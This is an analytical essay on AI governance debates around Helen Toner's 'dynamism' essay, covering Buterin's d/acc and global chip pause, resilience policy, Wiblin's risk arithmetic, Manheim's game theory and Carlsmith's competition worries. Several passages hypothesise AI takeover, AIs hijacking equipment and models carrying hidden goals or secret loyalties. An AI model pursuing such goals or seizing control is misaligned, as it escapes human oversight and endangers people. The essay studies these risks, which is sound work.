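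Buterin introduced d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after Andreessen's manifesto. The *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but doesn't believe that pursuing profit will automatically lead people to the right technologies. He wants people to build things that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filters and rapid vaccines against pandemics, more secure operating systems, and infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break down.

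He has a political reason for caring about defence. Switzerland leaves much power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum, and he thinks it survived partly because mountains are easy to defend. Where attack is easier, people live in constant danger of catastrophe, or someone offers to protect them and stays in charge permanently. Better defences would give people less reason to accept a protector.

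Buterin calls d/acc a rebranding of differential technological development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. That emphasis matters more than "rebranding" suggests. Bostrom's surveillance tag is a protective technology, so someone who cared only about the order in which technologies arrive could want governments to develop it quickly. Buterin cites the tag as an example of what goes wrong when people pursue defence but neglect decentralisation. He argues that central authorities are often the source of the risk, and notes that research funded by several major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic.

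D/acc has a lot in common with dynamism as Toner understands it, since Buterin also wants to preserve human agency and distrusts plans that depend on good people being in charge. But Buterin has views about which technologies people should build, while Postrel's rules concern how people may act regardless of what they build. That difference is probably why Toner couldn't reconcile d/acc with dynamism. Somebody has to decide which technologies are defensive, and if a government agency decides, d/acc starts to look technocratic.

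Buterin's 2025 essay offers a partial solution. He suggests making people legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment, for instance by hacking it, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give owners a reason to secure their computers and laboratories but let them work out how, which fits Postrel's first two rules fairly well. He also wants new ways to fund defensive projects that benefit everyone but make little money, without a central planner choosing among them. He admits that quadratic funding, a method he helped develop, has often turned into a popularity contest.

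He does not think that decentralisation lasts without deliberate effort. The share of Ethereum's network running the most widely used software fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent only because people worked to reduce it. He fears that a balance among many superintelligent AIs would be even less stable, since the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead. He also dislikes the idea of a single project. In each of nine small online polls he ran, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolise it. In the long term, he hopes people will gradually merge with their machines, through brain implants and eventually perhaps by uploading their minds.

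In *d/acc*, Buterin accepts a centrally controlled slowdown as a last resort. Safety advocates had told him that superintelligence might be only a few years away, too soon for defensive technology to be ready. If liability proved insufficient, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could exempt an army or a favoured company.

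This would centralise enormous power, because any of the three bodies could stop the chips by refusing to sign. But that power would be hard to use to favour anyone, and Buterin would exempt consumer hardware. He regards both liability and the pause as stopgaps, since he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. Like Toner's friction, the pause would give people time to build defences.

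### Resilience as public policy

Kapoor and Narayanan recommend a policy much like Toner's but start from a different view of AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capable models to keep improving quickly and to stay widely available. But they think people and organisations change more slowly than the technology, and so will determine how quickly it has effects. They call resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want to make it central.

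Toner's case against nonproliferation rests mainly on falling costs, and Kapoor and Narayanan add a political argument. If restrictions delay proliferation by only a few months, a government that wants more time has to restrict more, starting with open-weight models, then the model access that companies sell, and perhaps research itself. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat all these restrictions, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared.

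Their main precedent is software that searches automatically for security flaws. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems. By contrast, the American government tried to restrict encryption software but eventually had to give up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The two concede that the early internet was rough and that fifteen-year-olds could knock major websites offline.

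However, Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow change implies that resilience will be harder to achieve. They admit that an attacker can use a new AI capability without waiting for slow organisational adoption. But to defend itself, a hospital has to find the money, buy the tools and train its staff, so the bottlenecks that delay AI's benefits also delay defences. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably answer that this is why the work has to start now. They argue, plausibly, that governments have done so little of it because resilience needs new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company more or less alone.

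The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to Woollaston (2026) in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* promises significant cybersecurity resources for important organisations that cannot afford the protection that large companies have.

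Toner would welcome most of this programme, but she is more worried than Kapoor and Narayanan about systems that could outthink the people trying to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues do take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If that gap closes quickly, slow-moving institutions will have less time to adapt than Kapoor and Narayanan's policy assumes.

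## Objections to the essay and Toner's answers

The essay has had a modest audience, much of it among people who already worry about AI. It is a main reading in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, which opens an online course on the race to AGI. BlueDot also offers an audio version of Toner's *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*, with a summary that describes her as calling for "dynamist" solutions, which makes her sound surer of the answer than she is. Lizka (2025) quoted the essay at length and with approval in *Notes on dynamism, power, & virtue* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of the eight posts on Toner's newsletter between April and July 2025, the essay had the second fewest likes (57, against 350 for the most popular) but the second most comments (20). Postrel, Thierer and Buterin do not seem to have replied to it.

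### Survival and the price of concentrated power

Toner agrees that dynamism is no use to people who are dead or powerless. But many obvious ways to prevent loss of control concentrate power, and many obvious ways to spread power make that loss harder to prevent. This leaves open how much concentration of power people should accept for a better chance of survival. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, thinks the answer depends heavily on how likely each disaster is.

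Some invented numbers show how much the probabilities matter. Suppose that putting all advanced AI under a single project would cut the risk of an AI takeover by 40 percent of whatever it was before, but would add a 10 percent chance of a lasting autocracy. Suppose also that the autocracy would be 80 percent as bad as the takeover. If the original risk is *p*, the project is worth having when

0.4 × *p* > 0.1 × 0.8,

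which means when *p* is above 20 percent.

According to Wiblin, equally informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, and they still disagree after years of discussion. If the chance is 1 in 2, the project's benefit is 0.20, which outweighs its harm of 0.08. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the benefit is 0.0004 and the harm is 200 times as large. Two people who hate tyranny and extinction equally could therefore disagree about the project because they estimate this chance differently.

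The other numbers are just as uncertain. If the project cut the risk of takeover by only 10 percent, even somebody who put that risk at 1 in 2 should reject it. If a reliable way to make the project give up its power afterwards halved the chance of autocracy, the project would be worth doing at any takeover risk above 10 percent. Toner wants people who favour concentration to work on finding such a way. Lizka has watched people seek influence for altruistic purposes and then not use it as they had said they would, which is a reason to doubt that this would be easy. That is only one person's impression, but there is little better evidence.

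Toner calls her own view the more pessimistic one. When Wiblin asked what happens if both risks are medium, she added that both might be high. Somebody might think that leaving power spread out carries a 50 percent chance of takeover, while concentrating it in a single project carries a 30 percent chance of takeover and a 25 percent chance of autocracy. The two options come out exactly equal in the sum above, but it matters more that both are dreadful.

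Wiblin also thinks safety advocates accepted concentration so readily because in the 2000s they mostly expected an AI to improve itself very fast, perhaps without much computing power, so that whoever built it would end up with overwhelming power in any case. If that were true, a single project would add almost no risk of autocracy, and even a small reduction in the risk of takeover would justify it. In 2025 Wiblin thought people believed this view much less than they had fifteen years earlier, though they still talked in ways that assumed it. Amodei's proposal a year later for speed limits on AI's self-improvement suggests that at least part of the view has come back.

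Much of the disagreement about *p* depends on whether AI will remain a tool. If it has no goals of its own, Toner says, the takeover scenarios don't really arise, but people can still use it to seize power. She told 80,000 Hours that she doesn't yet know whether it will remain a tool. She therefore wants much more funding for what she calls the science of AI, meaning research into how models generalise from their training and why they fail in such odd ways. At present people mostly have to try a system to find out whether it will work. Since the choice can reverse depending on *p*, better evidence about *p* might be more useful than another argument about values.

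Wiblin and Toner would also both like to find measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other. Wiblin's best example is research into detecting hidden goals in a model. A goal might arise by accident in training, or someone planning a coup might insert a secret loyalty to himself, and the same techniques might expose either. Toner adds better technical knowledge in government and a say for workers at the AI companies, as well as taxes and antitrust law if the only problem is that AI is expensive to build. She thinks the safety community tends to dismiss such measures because none of them is a complete solution. Some people in the community have a reason to do so, since a measure that helps somewhat is little comfort to anyone who thinks loss of control is overwhelmingly likely, as the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues.

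The survival objection also applies to misuse. Wiblin pointed out that many people reject adaptation buffers because they see no good way to adapt to amateurs who can create pandemics. He had recently interviewed Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who has a plan for making society resilient to new pandemics, but Wiblin thought the plan would be hard to carry out and might not work. Toner answered, as she had in April, that the models will spread anyway. By the sum above, controls that don't reduce the risk are not worth imposing, however large *p* is.

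Toner is less convincing when she says that people overstate how inevitable severe misuse is. A reader had told her how easy it would be to tip a truckload of poison into a city's treated water. She found this encouraging because, as far as she knew, nobody had done it. But most people who want to commit mass murder have lacked the patience or skill to do it, and AI could change that. Her better argument is that an attacker would still face many obstacles, including police surveillance of terrorist groups, checks on DNA orders, and chatbots that refuse to help.

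### Whether dynamism can survive fast change

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, replied to Toner in *The Fragility of Naive Dynamism* (2025). He argues that two of Postrel's rules take time to work, the one that lets people make enduring commitments and the one that lets them set up nested, competing frameworks. People have to learn how far they can trust a commitment and which frameworks are good, and they can't if the world changes faster than they learn.

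Manheim reaches this conclusion through game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Cooperation is much easier to sustain when the same players meet repeatedly, especially if they don't know which round will be the last. Suppose each player gets 3 points a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual betrayal, a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5, and one betrayal ends the cooperation for good. A player who betrays gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so he should betray only if he expects less than one later round. If the game has a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round, he can expect nine more rounds and should cooperate. If new technology keeps changing the game, so that the chance of another round under the same rules falls to 40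 percent, he can expect only two thirds of a round and should betray.

These numbers are not Manheim's, and they are more favorable to dynamism than his argument is, because the players know the odds. He distinguishes probability, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't know the payoffs and may not even know whether they are still in the same game. He thinks that under uncertainty, cooperation will not emerge or will soon collapse.

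Manheim cites Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) on what this does to a society. Toffler argued that accelerating change leaves people disoriented and overloaded, and that societies must manage its pace or they will stop functioning properly. Manheim thinks the last twenty years of social media and algorithmic feeds arguably prove Toffler right, some thirty years late. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one example, particularly as people still disagree about how much harm social media has done. Toffler's work is also difficult to use as an argument for more planning, because he expected technocracy to fail for being too slow and observed that its planners treated forecasts of one or two years as long-range.

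Manheim also replaces Bostrom's image of drawing balls from an urn, which suggests a single player making one choice at a time. In Manheim's picture, a great many people move through an enormous space of possible technologies, and none of them controls the direction. Most steps hardly matter, but some open up several very different paths. Machine vision and large databases, for example, made mass surveillance possible without making it inevitable. A few regions of the space are attractors, states that a system falls into and does not leave, such as extinction and perpetual dictatorship.

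Manheim's map is still a metaphor, and it doesn't show how close the nearest attractor is. But it improves on Bostrom's urn in a way that helps Toner, by grouping permanent control with extinction as places where all further change ends. Bostrom treats control as the remedy for a black ball. Toner's complaint about solving AI risk by massively concentrating power is very close to Manheim's view.

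He suggests that people stop talking about progress as one thing. He says building houses, power stations and transport is almost always good, and that governments obstruct it far too much. He distinguishes this from advancing the most disruptive technologies, such as advanced AI and synthetic biology. He would let people build bridges without asking everybody's permission, but he wants a collective decision about whether to create AI that is smarter than people.

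The line is hard to draw, as his own example of cars shows. They look like plain material progress, yet he credits them with the counterculture of the 1950s and the sexual revolution, because they let young people get away from the neighbours. He also says he wants no more technocratic planning, and puts his hopes in norms and cultural narratives. Norms might make a reckless company unpopular, but it is hard to see how they would stop it unless somebody enforced them.

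Manheim calls Toner's essay excellent, agrees that she has identified a key dimension of the dispute and says he doesn't think they disagree. He adapts a quip about utilitarianism to recommend moving two thirds of the way from stasis to dynamism and then stopping. Toner's best hope is that AI will develop gradually, which amounts to admitting that dynamism needs time. They differ mostly over whether to rely on luck for that time. If dynamism requires a slower pace, dynamists have a reason to support speed limits for the most advanced models, even though some central authority would have to set them.

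### Whether competition destroys agency

Postrel includes competition in her definition of dynamism, and Toner adds human agency. Competition and human agency might not be compatible in the long run. Existing work on this problem bears directly on Toner's essay, though it was not a response to it.

In July 2025 the computer scientist David Duvenaud and his colleagues held a workshop on what a stable civilisation might look like after AGI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises the talks, beginning with "Can Goodness Compete?" by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith assumes that biological humans will eventually be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. But he thinks AI systems might do all the competing on behalf of human values, much as a security guard can protect your children without sharing your love for them.

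Carlsmith then separates two ways in which competition could still ruin things. In the first, as in an arms race, both sides end up with bigger arsenals than either wanted. He is fairly hopeful about such cases, since both sides would gain from an enforceable agreement to stop. He worries more about the second, in which some competitors win because of what they value. The usual reassurance is that good people can copy any strategy that works. On this view, someone who wants a happy universe and someone who wants one full of paperclips would gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they used them.

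This fails against what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which no other agent would do. Nobody can make an agreement with a locust either, because there is nothing it would rather do than grow and consume. The same handicap exists in more ordinary cases. An honest competitor has fewer options than one who will lie, and a society that protects frail human beings has a weakness that its rivals don't share.

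Carlsmith considers preventing the competition by forbidding people to create such agents, or by limiting growth and the build-up of military power. He finds this frightening and lists the totalitarian and stagnant forms it could take, but he still thinks the best futures probably need a good deal of it. That conclusion is uncomfortable for a dynamist, because it means some central control might be permanent. But Carlsmith is talking about the very long term, and he says explicitly that the next hundred years are undecided. He also wonders whether a world of unlimited competition would be as bleak as it sounds, since its inhabitants would have to be clever enough to build spaceships and might well be conscious.

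Work on gradual disempowerment makes the worry more immediate. According to this work, institutions have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and may serve them less well once AI can fill those roles, even if no AI rebels. At the workshop, Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological competition can push states to cut protections for their own citizens, as it sometimes has in the past. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which citizens can keep their welfare under certain conditions, for example when only two states compete. This is reassuring about states, but a dynamist will not like the two-state condition, because it resembles the old argument for having fewer AI projects.

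Toner sees at least part of the danger. Her essay says that one threat to a dynamic future is people gradually giving up their ability to steer, and in her interview with 80,000 Hours she gave an example of how this could happen. An army that observes, decides and acts faster than its enemy has a huge advantage, so commanders have a reason to hand decisions to machines even if they would prefer to make those decisions themselves. She raised this against Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, which leaves out military AI. It is an equally strong objection to any dynamist who expects competition to protect human agency.

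Toner's best reply is probably that Postrel never advocated competition without rules. A general ban on building agents whose only goal is to expand would leave everybody else free to experiment, just as a ban on murder does. Lizka similarly proposes minimal boundaries that keep society stable without locking in a particular future, though it is unclear whether such boundaries would be strong enough. Richard Ngo suggested at the workshop that very unequal beings might live together as parents and children do. This arrangement could be kind, but small children don't make the important decisions, so it would meet Toner's standard only if people kept far more say than small children have.

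Duvenaud said after the workshop that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He had hoped the workshop would make this lack of a plan obvious, but worried it would instead suggest that experts had the problem under control. His remark is no more damaging to Toner than to people who want a single project, since they rarely have a plan for what comes afterwards either.

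### Whether the distinction sorts policies well

Toner concedes that dynamism may be just another of the "feel-good terms" people use for a good future. Unlike many such terms, though, it rules out some futures. A benevolent dictatorship with excellent hospitals might claim to promote human flourishing, but it could not claim to be dynamist if it let nobody try another way of living.

A harder test is whether the word "dynamist" helps anyone choose between policies such as mandatory audits. Toner counts outside audits as dynamist because they make a company's promises credible. But if the law requires them, a central authority imposes them on everyone and relies on experts to carry them out. That looks rather stasist, because Knowledge Problem describes stasists as wanting change to follow a known, predictable process.

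A more sensible dividing line is what the audit is meant to make predictable. Compulsion can't be the line, because courts also compel people to keep their contracts, and Postrel's third rule depends on that. If an auditor checks whether a company ran the tests it promised, the company's word becomes more reliable and everyone remains free to decide what to do about the result. But letting an auditor decide which models may exist makes the future itself more predictable, which is what Postrel objects to. A law that starts with the first kind of audit could end up with the second if officials began to treat a bad report as grounds for a ban. The distinction therefore works fairly well for particular audit designs, but not for audits as a category.

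Some of Toner's other positions are harder to reconcile with the essay. She told 80,000 Hours that there is a very solid case for controlling exports of certain chipmaking equipment to China, such as the lithography machines that only one Dutch company can make. Wiblin suggested that worries about concentrated power count somewhat against export controls, since keeping nearly all the computing power in the United States would leave other countries at its mercy. Toner said this was probably right as far as it went, but she hadn't thought about it much.

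She also suggested that the precautionary friction for open frontier models might last six, twelve or eighteen months. If rivals publish equivalent models within a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, the delay works only if they wait too, and getting them all to wait would probably require a rule.

Toner thinks the world muddled through with nuclear weapons, but competently, thanks to a massive international treaty and a huge monitoring apparatus that clearly reduced the danger. That was nonproliferation, the approach she rejects for AI misuse. Her positions are consistent, because enriching uranium has stayed difficult while copying an AI capability quickly becomes cheap. But both judgements depend mostly on the cost of the technology and very little on the contrast between dynamism and stasis. Similarly, she supports controls on chipmaking equipment because China can't easily buy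 it elsewhere, and says controls on light bulbs would be pointless.

Toner has been relaxed about the limits of her terms before. In April 2025 she suggested explaining AI alignment as "steerability", because "alignment" leads people to ask what the AI should be aligned to before they ask whether anybody can direct it. By November she thought "steerability" wasn't quite right either, because it blurs the difference between shaping a model in training and steering it in use. She would presumably defend "dynamism" in the same way, as a word that makes people notice a drawback they had been ignoring. Somebody who already has that drawback in mind and wants to know whether a particular control is justified will need to look at how well the control works and who would hold the power.
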